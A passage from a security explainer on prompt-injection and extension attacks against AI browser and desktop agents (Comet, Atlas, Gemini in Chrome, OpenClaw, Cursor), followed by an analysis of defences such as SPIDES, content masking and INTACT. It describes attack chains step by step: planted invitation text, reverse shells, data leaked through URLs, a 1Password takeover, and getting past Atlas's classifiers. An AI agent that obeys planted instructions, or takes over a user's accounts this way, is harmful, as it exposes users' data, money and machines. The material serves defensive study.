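In Agent127, planted text leads the agent to open a local tool's web page and use the tool much as its owner would, so the attack works even if the local service has no flaw. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* also reports that Zenity showed that attackers could reach developer tools on the victim's machine through Comet, Gemini in Chrome, and Edge.

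In Gemini's case, the tool was Jupyter, a widely used notebook server. According to Zenity, the agent used it to open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop a reverse shell, because the victim's computer starts the connection.

A notebook suits this attack because it is built to run whatever code someone types into it. The usual protections for a local service don't help much. The requests pass an origin check because they come from the notebook's own page. A login check would have stopped AutoJack, but it may not stop Agent127, because the agent can use the existing session if the user has already signed in to the notebook in that browser. The remaining defenses are the browser, which can refuse to open the page, and the model, which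 can decline to follow the planted text.

Comet also opened a reverse shell through Ollama and Open WebUI. Ollama runs language models on the user's computer, and Open WebUI provides a chat page for them. Zenity does not explain how the agent got from the chat page to a command line. In Edge, the agent used pgAdmin, a web console for managing PostgreSQL databases, to corrupt an entire database. Zenity does not claim that the Edge attack gave control of the machine.

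Zenity says that Comet opened localhost pages freely, while Edge and Gemini in Chrome tried to prevent their agents from doing so. The researchers quickly got past both blocks. In his talk abstract, Bargury attributes "untethered localhost access" to Gemini and Edge, which is hard to reconcile with any block. He may have written the abstract before the vendors added one, or meant that the blocks had little effect.

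Zenity has not explained how it got past the blocks. One general weakness of such blocks is that several addresses can lead to the same computer. These include localhost, 127.0.0.1 and any public domain name that its owner has pointed at a loopback address. A filter that compares the text of an address has to anticipate all of them. The browser can do better by looking up the name and then checking the resulting network address before it connects.

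*Agentic anarchy*, SC Media's report on the Black Hat talk, says that Zenity managed to make Gemini open a malicious web address only by supplying the address in pieces for Gemini to put together. This is another reason to check addresses late, because a filter that scans incoming text may never see the complete address, but the browser must have it before it can open the page. SC Media does not say whether Zenity used this method to reach localhost.

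Chrome limits which origins an agent may use. Google designed these limits to contain a hijacked agent, but they could also help here, since an agent answering a calendar invitation doesn't need access to a notebook server. It is unclear whether the limits applied to localhost in the version that Zenity attacked. A complete ban on local pages would hinder developers, who use agents to check unfinished websites on their own machines.

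There is little evidence for Agent127. Zenity's public account is two short paragraphs, with no browser versions, success rates or steps others could repeat. By late July 2026, shortly before the talk, Zenity Labs had published detailed posts on other Comet attacks but none on Agent127.

The press accounts also differ from Zenity's. SC Media describes a demonstration in which a calendar invitation led Comet to take over a whole PC in about five seconds, and says Comet could do this because it could read and write local files. Zenity attributes the reverse shell in Comet to Open WebUI. These may have been two separate demonstrations. The difference matters because Perplexity's later block on file addresses would not, by itself, stop Comet from opening a chat page on localhost.

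SC Media also reports that the researchers could not make Gemini tamper with the user's local files. But a reverse shell through Jupyter would normally give the attacker any files that the notebook server can reach. Both statements can be true if SC Media meant that Gemini could not open files directly. SC Media also says Google patched everything Zenity reported, but someone would need the original steps to check the localhost fix independently.

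### OpenClaw: a page that talks straight to the agent

In the OpenClaw attack, the victim only has to open a hostile page in an ordinary browser. The page's script then connects directly to the agent's controls. The agent doesn't have to visit or read the page, which contains no text meant for a model.

OpenClaw's central program, called the gateway, runs as a WebSocket service on port 18789. It manages conversations with the model, stores settings and passes commands to "nodes", which are companion apps on the user's phone or other computers. By default, it accepts connections only over loopback. It also requires either a long random token or a password the user has chosen.

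Luz found that three weaknesses combined to let a web page in:

- **The origin check covered only some clients.** Each program that connects to the gateway states what kind of client it is. The gateway checked the origin of clients that said they were the web dashboard or the chat page, but not of those that said they were the command-line tool. A script on a web page could claim to be the command-line tool, and the gateway then ignored the hostile origin that the browser had correctly reported.
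- **Local connections could guess passwords without limit.** The gateway allowed other clients ten attempts a minute and locked them out for five minutes if they exceeded that. It did not count failed attempts from 127.0.0.1 at all.
- **Local devices needed no approval.** A new device normally has to wait for the user to accept it. The gateway accepted new devices automatically if they connected from 127.0.0.1, as a browser on the same machine does.

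Oasis Security's script made more than 300 password guesses a second from the browser. Luz calculates that at that speed it would get through 10,000 likely passwords in about 30 seconds and 100,000 in roughly five minutes. The attack works only if the victim's password is on the list of guesses. A long random token would have resisted it, because no practical list would contain one.

Luz writes that the normal limit on password guesses would have been effective if it had applied to local connections, but it would have protected unusual passwords much better than very common ones. At ten guesses a minute, trying 100,000 passwords would take about a week, and few people leave a hostile page open that long. Trying the 100 most common passwords would take only ten minutes.

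Once connected, the script had administrator rights. It could send the agent instructions, read past conversations and logs, and list the user's other devices. Luz also lists functions for adding scheduled jobs, which could let an attacker's instructions keep running after the victim closes the page. Other functions could change the rules for which commands a connected device runs without asking, so those rules are weak protection against an attacker who controls the agent.

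Oasis Security demonstrated the attack from an unrelated website, stopping once it had exchanged messages with the user's agent. The company, which sells products that control what agents can access, says the likely result for a typical developer is equivalent to a full compromise of the workstation. The demonstration did not show this, and the result depends on what the user has connected. The gateway also removes passwords and keys from the settings it shows, and connected devices can apply their own restrictions. Even so, an attacker who can instruct an agent that reads the user's messages and runs commands has most of what they need for a serious attack.

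OpenClaw's developers rated the flaw high severity and released a fix in version 2026.2.25 within a day. Oasis Security does not say which of the three weaknesses the fix removed. This matters to anyone checking for variants, because a fix that only limited password guesses would still let a page connect with a password it had obtained another way.

The same pattern can appear when developers sandbox an agent to make it safer. Cyera's *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* examines NemoClaw, a package that runs an agent in a container and connects it to Ollama on the host computer. Ollama normally listens only on loopback, which a container cannot reach, so NemoClaw made it listen on every network interface while displaying a message that Ollama was "on localhost". Other computers on the same network might then be able to connect too, unless a firewall blocked them. Cyera describes an attack on this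 setup that begins with a visit to one website. A reviewer should check which addresses a service actually listens on, since the on-screen message can be misleading.

### What the browser's local-network permission covers

Browsers have started to ask users before a public website can contact their computer or home network. This permission could stop attacks like AutoJack and the one on OpenClaw before they reach a badly protected service. Both attacks use WebSockets, however, and in February 2026 most browsers did not ask about those. Luz gives the position at that time:

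| Browser | Ordinary requests from a public page to the user's computer | WebSockets to the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome from version 142, Edge from version 143 | The browser asks the user, if the page came over HTTPS | Allowed without asking |
| Firefox from version 147 | The browser asks the user, but by default only with tracking protection set to Strict | The same as for ordinary requests |
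| Safari | No permission prompt | Blocked if the page came over HTTPS and the WebSocket is unencrypted |

Firefox was introducing its restrictions gradually, so most of its users did not yet have them. Safari's block comes from a general rule against secure pages making insecure connections, so it would not apply to a hostile page served over plain HTTP. Chrome's developers had said that they would extend the permission to WebSockets "soon" but had not named a version. Current versions of Chrome may therefore behave differently, and a reviewer should test the exact version in use.

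The permission also does not seem to stop Agent127. Luz describes it as a control on requests that a public page makes to a local address. In Agent127, the agent opens the local tool's page directly, as a user does by typing localhost into the address bar. That page then communicates with its own service, so no public page contacts the local network. Extending the permission to WebSockets would not change this. The browser would need a separate rule on which addresses its agent may open.

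It is unclear whether an agent could grant the permission itself, and this probably depends on how the agent operates the browser. A browser normally shows a permission prompt in its own interface, outside the web page, so an agent that can only click on page content should not be able to reach it. A desktop computer-use agent can also click outside the page, so it might be able to click "Allow" as a user would. A headless browser has no window in which to show a prompt, and the developer's program may set its permissions in advance.

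A tester can check whether an agent can approve the browser's permission prompt for local access. The tester has the agent open a harmless public test page that requests a local address and tells it to approve any prompt. If the agent can do so, the permission is a soft boundary in that product. The browser can keep it a hard boundary by accepting an answer only from the user, through a control the agent cannot operate.

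## What changes when the agent can reach files, password managers, extensions or the whole desktop?

The same planted text does more damage as the agent gains more powers. A calendar invitation that could make a simple browser agent leak an email can make a more powerful one send out files from the user's disk, hand over a password vault or run the attacker's program. Browser extensions add a different risk, because a malicious extension can give the agent instructions without planting text on a web page.

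### From a calendar invitation to the user's files

Any browser will show the folders on the user's computer if the user types a file:// address. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how the researchers first confirmed that Comet's agent would open such addresses when its user asked, and then made it do so for an attacker. The attack begins when the user asks Comet to accept a meeting:

1. Comet reads the invitation. The visible part looks normal, and the planted text comes after a long run of blank lines.
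2. The planted text imitates a button for accepting the meeting, which sends the agent to the attacker's website in the background.
3. The website presents the next steps as part of accepting the meeting. A button there leads to the folders on the user's disk.
4. The agent looks through the folders, finds a file of login details and reads it.
5. The agent adds the file's contents to the address of a page on the attacker's server and opens that page. The server records the address, so the attacker now has the contents.

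The last step needs no upload or extra permission because the browser treats it as an ordinary page load. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user only after the data had been sent, and in another, which ran entirely in the background, it gave no warning. According to *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity's shorter account, the whole attack takes less than a minute, so a user is unlikely to notice in time to stop it.

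The imitation button worked because Comet gives its model a list of the buttons and links on a page, each with an identifier, and the planted text copied that format. The text also copied the format of Comet's internal reminders, and the model treated both as genuine. Comet's code could check whether a listed button exists on the page, but this would not stop the agent from following a web address in the planted text.

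Step 3 is harder to explain because Chromium, the open-source browser on which Comet is built, normally blocks links from websites to local files. Zenity Labs writes that the button redirected the agent to a local file but doesn't say why this rule did not apply. The agent may have opened the file's address itself, as a user can by typing it.

The researchers used their own accounts and a file of dummy credentials. They adjusted the invitation repeatedly and say it eventually worked reliably with many different user requests, but they publish no success rate. A real attacker could practise on their own copy of Comet, then send the victim a single invitation. Zenity Labs points out that the practice runs are easy to notice, which gives the vendor a chance to spot the attacker beforehand.

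On a developer's computer, the stolen files could include keys to company servers and cloud accounts. Perplexity later blocked file addresses, which prevents step 4 but not step 5, so an attacker can still use a page address to send out anything else the agent can read.

### From the same invitation to a password vault

Zenity Labs used this route again in an attack on 1Password, a password manager that Perplexity had integrated with Comet in September 2025. The file block would not have helped because the agent reached the stored passwords through 1Password's website.

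Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires both the account password and a Secret Key, a code created on the user's own device that 1Password cannot recover. A stolen password alone is therefore not enough. But a user who has unlocked the 1Password browser extension has already passed these checks. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post on the vault attack reports that, in the configuration tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to the 1Password website.

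In the first version of the attack, the agent opened the vault, searched for a login, revealed its password and sent it out in a URL. In the second, the agent took over the account. It opened the account settings, had the extension fill in the current password and set a new one chosen by the attacker. It then copied the Secret Key from the recovery document that 1Password offers after a password change. This gave the attacker everything needed to sign in elsewhere, while Comet reported to the user that it had dealt with the meeting.

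The agent only did things that the signed-in user could do, so nobody had to break 1Password's encryption or guess the Secret Key. 1Password's design protects against people who are not signed in. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, and Zenity reports that 1Password attributed the root cause to how Perplexity's browser runs its agent.

That is a fair account of the code, but 1Password's default settings affected how far the agent could get. With a shorter unlock period and no automatic sign-in, the vault would often have been locked when the agent tried to open it. 1Password has since added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask the user, in a pop-up the agent cannot see, before filling in a password. Zenity Labs writes that the attack would have failed with both options on, but both are off by default. Those options would probably not help a user who had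 already signed in to the vault in another tab.

Either of two common protections for company accounts would have stopped the takeover, but the agent could still have sent out the passwords stored in the open vault. If the account had required a second factor, such as a code from a phone, the attacker could not have signed in with the stolen details. If the employer had managed the login through single sign-on, the agent could not have changed the password without an administrator's approval.

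### When another extension controls the agent

Many extensions, including ad blockers, have permission to change web pages and network traffic, but they should not be able to control the browser itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw in Chrome (CVE-2026-0628) that gave extensions a way around that limit.

Chrome's Gemini panel displays a web page that anyone can also open in an ordinary tab. Chrome allows extensions to add code to the page in a tab by design, and doing so gives them no special powers. In the panel, however, Chrome gives the page access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone so that Gemini can carry out its tasks. Chrome still let extensions alter the page there, so an extension's code could use all of that access.

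The user only had to open Gemini. The researchers could then turn on the camera and microphone without asking, open local files and take screenshots of any HTTPS site. They could also show a fake login form in the panel, which people have good reason to trust because it is part of the browser. The added code sent its commands straight to Chrome, so it didn't matter how well the model resisted planted text. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome version 143.0.7499.192.

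In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security, another security company, described similar attacks, called BragJack, on four more products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that each product has a browser component that can see pages and act, and that accepts commands from a web page the vendor controls. BragJack takes over the vendor's page and sends commands from there.

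The Hacker News reproduces Forever Security's list of what the extension gained in each product. The technology site Clubic, in *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*, and the consulting firm Ankura (2026) describe how the extension got in.

| Product | How the extension got in | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | It altered the Gemini page inside the panel | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone, but not control of the agent |
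| Comet | It ran code on a poorly protected Perplexity test site that the agent trusted | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots and browsing history |
| Edge | It inserted a prompt while the agent was switching between its "Think" and "Do" modes | Control of the agent |
| Opera Neon | It used a variant of the same technique | Control of the agent |
| Claude in Chrome | It used a trusted marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel | Control of the agent |

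In the Comet demonstration, the extension had the agent summarise the five latest emails in a test account and send the summary to another address.

Weizman calls the technique "prompt forcing". The extension's prompt arrives in the place meant for the user's request, like the prompts that Lee and colleagues forged. Their attack needed a working browser exploit, but BragJack needs only an installed extension.

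An extension that can change every website can already read the user's webmail, so controlling the agent may add little to its powers. It gains much more if the agent can reach local files or the camera. Control of the agent also matters more when the extension has permission for only one site, because it can then use the agent to reach all the others.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that an extension with access only to claude.ai could make Claude in Chrome start a task to read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. Anthropic had already limited requests from claude.ai to nine fixed tasks, so the rogue extension could not write its own prompt. But Claude's extension did not check whether a person or a script had clicked the button that started a task. By default,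 the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran immediately.

All of these attacks require the victim to have a malicious extension installed, and The Hacker News describes BragJack as a research demonstration with no known use by criminals. Careful users are still at some risk because, as Unit 42 notes, attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to their existing users. The evidence is strongest for Chrome and Edge, where the flaws have CVEs and the vendors have released fixes. For the other three products, the evidence comes from Forever Security's own account.

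The accounts also differ on what the user has to do. The article in The Hacker News mentions a single click, but according to the table it reproduces, none of the five attacks needs one. Unit 42's account of the Chrome flaw includes a click to open Gemini.

### What a desktop agent inherits

A program normally has the permissions of the account that starts it, so an agent that runs commands in the user's account can read and change the user's files, use saved keys and install software. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* counts any agent with this kind of access as a computer-use agent, including coding agents such as Cursor, which edit a project's files and run commands to test them.

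NVIDIA's researchers set up a fake software project called PyCronos on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Outsiders can usually report bugs there by opening issues, or propose code changes by opening pull requests. The researchers used both to attack agents working for the project's developers.

One attack began with a posted issue containing a command that supposedly reproduced a bug but downloaded and ran a hostile program. When a user asked the demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent to help with open issues, the agent read the command in a screenshot and ran it. The program then opened a reverse shell on the user's computer. Anthropic had warned that this version was vulnerable to prompt injection and that people should use it only in an isolated environment.

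Cursor read the same issue as text, identified the hostile command as dangerous and refused to run it. The researchers then moved the command into a Python package and opened a pull request that added the package to the project. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it fetched the proposed changes and installed the packages they required so that it could test them. Installing a Python package can run code written by its author, and here that code opened the reverse shell.

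Cursor's check failed because the text it examined no longer contained the hostile command. The attack also depended on Cursor's auto-run feature, which lets the agent run commands without asking. Requiring the user to approve each command might not have helped much, though, since installing a project's packages is a routine step in testing it. NVIDIA presented this work in August 2025, so it is weak evidence of how current versions of Cursor respond. But a current agent that installs a stranger's package in the user's account still gives that code the user's permissions.

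A malicious browser extension can also send tasks to a desktop agent. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes how an extension that controlled the claude.ai website used Dispatch to send its own tasks. Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar package, so the researchers sent a reassuring follow-up that appeared to come from the user. Claude then installed the package, which opened the Calculator app.

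The approval requests appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, so the extension clicked "Allow" itself. 1Password instead shows its pop-up where the agent cannot see it.

A malicious extension on one computer could run commands on another. For example, if an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, an extension on their home computer could run code on the laptop. Anthropic acknowledged the report and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October 2026. Weizman argues that the same weakness affects other Claude features that let a website control an agent on the user's machine, including Claude Code Remote Control.

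### Where to run the agent

The place where an agent runs determines what hostile code can reach once it starts. A container is a set of programs with its own view of the disk and network that still shares the core of the computer's operating system, the kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. With typical settings, the options compare as follows:

| Where the agent runs | What hostile code can reach | What it normally cannot reach |
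|---|---|---|
| The user's own account | The user's files, saved keys, local services and network | Other people's accounts and settings that need an administrator |
| A separate account on the same computer | Files shared with that account, local services and the network | The user's private files and browser sessions |
| A container | Folders and keys the user shares with it, and the network | The rest of the disk and programs running outside the container |
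| A virtual machine | Folders and accounts the user connects to it, and the network | The user's other files and programs |
| A vendor's remote machine | Files the user uploads and accounts the user connects | The user's own computer and home or office network |

A separate account isolates the agent least, because the agent can still reach local services, as the AutoGen Studio case showed. Some systems also let one account read some of another's files. A container isolates the agent more, but hostile code could escape through a flaw in the kernel that the container shares with the host. NVIDIA ranks a virtual machine above a container but reports no test comparing them.

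If Cursor had installed the hostile package in a virtual machine, the reverse shell would have given the attacker a command line there instead of on the developer's system. The attacker could still have taken the project's code and any keys stored with it. NVIDIA therefore recommends also limiting the virtual machine's outgoing connections and its access to company or personal data. A strict limit on outgoing connections would block the reverse shell. Such a limit is practical for a coding agent that uses a few known sites, but much less so for an agent that has to browse the open web.

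Isolation can also fail when files leave the isolated environment. If the agent shares a project folder with the user's computer, hostile code can alter the project. The altered code then runs with the user's full permissions the next time they start the project outside the container or virtual machine. The same can happen with changes that a developer downloads from a vendor's remote machine.

Agents that only browse can benefit from isolation too. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. Planted text could send the agent to a page that exploits an unfixed flaw, letting the attacker take over the browser itself.

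Running the agent in a virtual machine or on a vendor's remote machine does not protect the accounts it is signed in to. The 1Password attack could work just as well there if the user unlocked the vault. A separate browser profile, which Anthropic suggests for Claude in Chrome, would help against that attack if the user kept the vault out of the profile. According to Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security*, the agent in Brave's browser uses a separate profile by default, with its own cookies and storage.

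## Which protections hold when the model is fooled?

Once a model has accepted an attacker's instruction, the protections that still work are limits in code, and each stops only the effects it covers. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* is a useful test of this because OpenAI's Atlas browser had both hard and soft boundaries. The hard boundaries kept its agent from opening local files or localhost pages, and the soft ones were classifiers and confirmation steps for sensitive actions. Zenity calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it has tested.

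### Where Atlas gave way

Both of Zenity's attacks began with a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment sent the agent to the researchers' website. One attack went on to WhatsApp and the other to Amazon.

On the way to WhatsApp, the researchers met four limits:

- a classifier that looked for malicious pages
- a classifier that looked for injected instructions
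- a check on whether the user really wanted to act on a sensitive site
- a rule in the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, that the agent must ask before sending a message

All four depended on a model's judgement, and the researchers got past them by making the attack look harmless or like something the user wanted. Atlas then sent a phishing message to every contact in the victim's account. Its progress ribbon stayed red throughout, so Atlas had correctly classified WhatsApp as sensitive, but the warning did not stop the messages.

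Zenity Labs found through further testing that the check on sensitive sites used a classifier to assess the user's intent. The check had at first looked like a fixed block on WhatsApp's address, and a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have wrongly recorded it as a hard boundary.

In the Amazon attack, Atlas filled a cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it would not press the final purchase button. After a couple of days of failed attempts, the researchers concluded that Atlas's code blocked that click. They had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus placed the order. The request looked genuine because it came from the customer's signed-in session.

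The block covered one button, but the harm was an order charged to the victim's card. A hard boundary has to block the harmful effect by every route. A browser vendor cannot list every route on every shop's site, but its code could hold back everything the agent submits to a shop, including chat messages, once the agent has read text from strangers. The shop or the bank could also require approval on a device the agent cannot operate.

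Zenity shows both attacks on video but gives no success rates. It also studied Atlas from the outside, so its account of the purchase block is an inference from repeated failures. Nobody can check that account now because OpenAI has retired the browser.

### Chrome's layers

In a design for Chrome published in December 2025, Parker assumes that planted text can fool the planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses the next action. Other parts of the browser limit what the planner can do.

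One protection limits which origins the agent can use. The agent can read content from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. The gating function that chooses both sets receives no untrusted web content.

Another part, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that checks each proposed action and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, so a web page cannot directly plant instructions in its input. After a veto, the planner must revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user.

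| Part of the design | What decides | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on origins | A model judges which sites suit the task, and the browser enforces the result | Soft in choosing the sites, hard in keeping the agent off the rest |
| User Alignment Critic | A separate model | Soft |
| Limit on web addresses that the model writes | Code allows only known, public addresses | Hard |
| Confirmation before opening sensitive sites | Code checks a fixed list | Hard until the user answers |
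| Confirmation before signing in with a saved password | Parker does not specify, but the model has no direct access to the passwords | Probably hard until the user answers |
| Confirmation before purchases, messages and similar steps | Probably a classifier | Soft |
| Scan of every page for planted instructions | A classifier | Soft |

Comet leaked stolen text by putting it in a page address. The limit on web addresses should prevent this because an address containing stolen text would not be a known, public one. But a hijacked agent could still type the text into a site it already has permission to use.

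If the attack needs a new site, a version of the critic has to approve it. But the planner proposes the site, and by this point the planner is following the attacker's instructions. The Atlas attacks succeeded by making the attacker's steps look like part of the user's task. The critic has to judge whether a step really is part of that task, with less context than the planner had. Parker gives no figures for how often it judges correctly.

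The origin limits also miss some content within a permitted site. Chrome's design hides embedded frames from unrelated origins, but Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that another company's script can write text straight into the main page, which the browser then treats as the site's own. The first, simpler version may not have hidden every such frame either, since Gemini in Chrome read a frame from another origin in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

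Later announcements do not make clear whether Chrome now hides all such frames. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that the team was tuning the protections based on real-world use and had built more sets of test attacks. In August 2026, the trade publication ChannelLife reported that Chrome's history would mark background pages an agent visits as agent actions. That would help an administrator investigate an attack, but it would not block one.

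### Labels on information

Chrome's limits treat everything on a site alike. Information-flow control instead labels smaller pieces of data and checks those labels whenever the data could influence an action. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to browser agents.

In SPIDES, every piece of text on a page has two labels. One records whether the site's operator vouches for the text, so a shop would mark its prices as trusted and its customers' reviews as untrusted. The other lists who may read the text, namely the user and any permitted origins. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label their own pages. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

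The labels take effect as the agent works:

1. Before the model sees a page, the orchestrator replaces untrusted and private text with numbered placeholders.
2. The agent can put a placeholder into a form without reading the text behind it. It can also send the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer stays hidden too.
3. If the agent needs to read the text itself, it can reveal it. The agent's whole context then takes on the text's labels.
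4. Before each action, code compares the labels with a set of rules and asks the user to approve anything that breaks them.

The context starts out trusted and readable by everyone. Revealing untrusted text makes the whole context untrusted. Revealing text with a reader list R reduces the context's reader list from C to C ∩ R, the readers on both lists. Labels can therefore only become stricter during a task.

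The rules combine two conditions. An action meets the *trusted action* condition if neither the context nor the action's input contains anything untrusted. It meets the *permitted flow* condition if the destination is on the reader lists of both the context and the input.

| Action | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Opening a page, clicking or submitting a form on a trusted site | Trusted action |
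| The same steps on an untrusted site | Either condition |
| Typing or choosing an option without submitting, on any site | Either condition |
| Running code in a page | SPIDES always blocks it |

Trusted sites have the stricter rule because the user may be signed in there. The rule would have applied to the Amazon attack if X and Amazon had been on the user's list and had labelled their pages. The comment on X could not have redirected Atlas unless Atlas revealed it, and after that every click or submission on Amazon, including the message to Rufus, would have needed approval.

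Under the "either condition" rule, SPIDES lets the agent type private data into any site as long as nothing untrusted has influenced it, on the assumption that the agent is doing what the user asked. SPIDES would therefore probably not stop the accidental leaks that Wang and colleagues saw when they embedded one harmless page in another.

### What SPIDES stopped, and at what cost

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites that they built and labelled. They ran each task and attack five times on each of five models. In 50 of the attacks, the planted text was an instruction, and whenever that instruction reached the main model, the test program discarded the model's choice and carried out the attacker's actions. The test therefore measures what a defence stops after the model has failed.

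No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, which only checks data moving between origins, depending on the model. SPIDES's rules should block every attack in the test if the labels are correct and the user refuses every unsafe request, as the simulated user did. The result is good evidence that the code enforces the rules, but little evidence of how SPIDES would perform on real websites, where operators would have to write the labels and keep them accurate.

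With SPIDES, the agent completed about 86% of tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol, down from about 91% without a defence. Using Claude Opus 5.5, completion rose from about 58% to 67%, partly because SPIDES hid login details that had led the provider's safety filters to refuse some tasks. A run cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

Two of the MicroNet cases are counterexamples to origin-based rules. In one, the user asks the agent to check a discount on a deals site against the product's regular price on a shopping search engine. The agent has to carry the product's name from one site to the other, which is harmless, but SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs. SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of them.

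In the other case, a private message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The message and the profile are on the same site, so SOPGuard never intervened, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SPIDES prevented the leak every time by blocking the click on "Save changes", because the untrusted message had influenced the agent. It had already allowed the agent to type the address into the profile, because its reader lists name whole origins and so don't distinguish a public profile from the rest of the site. On a site that saves text as the user types, the address would leak without that click.

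### Hiding text, or reading it one piece at a time

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method. It also replaces untrusted text with placeholders, but the agent can query a quarantined model only for a yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a short list. An instruction to visit another site fits none of these formats, so it cannot reach the agent. If a task needs free text, such as a person's name, the user must approve the text first.

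In tests on ten custom websites, masking raised the cost of a task to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the undefended cost and did not reduce the share of tasks completed. The labelling work is modest, at 15 to 30 rules for each of the three real sites the researchers labelled by hand.

An attacker can still corrupt the answers. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent asks whether each hidden project name is "dotfiles", and a false "yes" would make it invite the colleague to the attacker's project. MicroNet included six attacks that planted false data in this way, and their success rate against masking was 43.3% to 63.3%. Masking's overall attack success rate on MicroNet was only 4.6% to 6.8%, because the other 50 attacks used instructions and all failed.

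Masking also fails if a label is wrong. Nikolić and colleagues planted attacks in GitLab, a site for software projects, and none succeeded. When they wrongly marked one element as trusted, 6% succeeded. They also had a model infer the labels from a page's structure, with all text removed so that the model could not be fooled. It found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about one in ten on GitLab.

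Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which company's script created or changed each element of a page, without needing the site's operator to label anything. On 1,270 real pages, a browser's usual attribution credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. INTACT also records what each element can do. A link, unlike a paragraph, can open a page.

The model then decides on one element at a time. It receives the user's request, that element and a list of the steps chosen so far, but no other element's text. Code ties each step to the element the model was given, so a planted instruction to click "Buy" cannot cause that click. INTACT also asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

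Iqbal simulated a fooled model by telling it to follow any instruction it found. On 1,091 real pages with one attack each, a conventional planner that reads the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. That rate is probably too low, because when Iqbal ran 20 of the failed attacks twice more, 18 succeeded at least once. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got as far as a request for the user's consent, and none got further. Nearly all of these used the attacker's own button or text field.

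INTACT took 83 seconds to plan a typical task instead of 2.5, although Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5. The model also cannot compare two prices on a page, because it never receives them together. A model used to evaluate the plans rated 10% of INTACT's as unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional planner's, but Iqbal did not run the plans to check whether the tasks succeeded.

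More seriously, INTACT trusts whatever the site itself delivers, which would include users' comments. The comment on X that misled Atlas would probably count as X's own content. Its text could not affect decisions about other elements, but if the comment contained a link, the agent could click it without asking. Iqbal's threat model also excludes attacks that span several pages, as both Atlas attacks did.

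| | SPIDES | Content masking | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies untrusted content | Operators of sites on the user's list | The site's operator, or a model | Code that tracks each script |
| What the main model reads | Trusted public text and whatever it reveals | Trusted text and restricted answers | One element at a time |
| What an attacker can still exploit | Wrong labels, or a careless approval | Wrong labels, or false answers | Text the site itself delivers, or a careless approval |
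| Cost compared with no defence | Roughly double | 1.05 to 1.84 times | 2.1 times, with planning taking 34 times as long |

### When the user has to decide

A confirmation prompt moves the decision from the model to the user. This helps only if the user has better information than the fooled model had.

A prompt written by the agent may not help the user spot an attack, because a fooled agent describes the attack as part of the task. In Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, the user approved a reasonable-looking plan that included access to Google Drive. It is safer for the browser's code to write the prompt from facts such as the recipient, the amount and the exact text that the agent will send. SOPGuard's pop-up shows the two origins involved, so the user can see where data is going, but it would not help with the public profile.

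When the user is asked to approve free text under content masking, they see the agent's question, the hidden content and the proposed answer. This is more informative, but the attacker may have written the hidden content and can use it to persuade the user as well.

Chrome's agent can also ask the user to complete the final step of a purchase. The user then sees the shop's own page instead of the agent's summary. In the Amazon attack, that page would normally have shown the changed delivery address, though the user would still have had to notice it.

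Approval prompts become less useful as they become more frequent. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so someone who gave an agent ten tasks a day would see about 18 requests, nearly all of them harmless. SOPGuard averaged 0.22, but it let far more attacks through.

INTACT would not have interrupted the user on 979 of Iqbal's 1,091 ordinary tasks. On 58 of the other 112, the prompt would have been about a cookie or consent dialog, and on 22 about the site's own content on another domain. Prompts like these teach people to click "Allow" without reading. Iqbal's system also records whether an action can be undone, so a browser could prompt only for actions that can't be.

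These figures measure how often a user would have to decide, but not whether the user would decide correctly. Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who always answers correctly, and Iqbal counted prompts but didn't test how people respond. The research that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite on warnings and permission requests suggests that real users would do worse.

### What soft boundaries add

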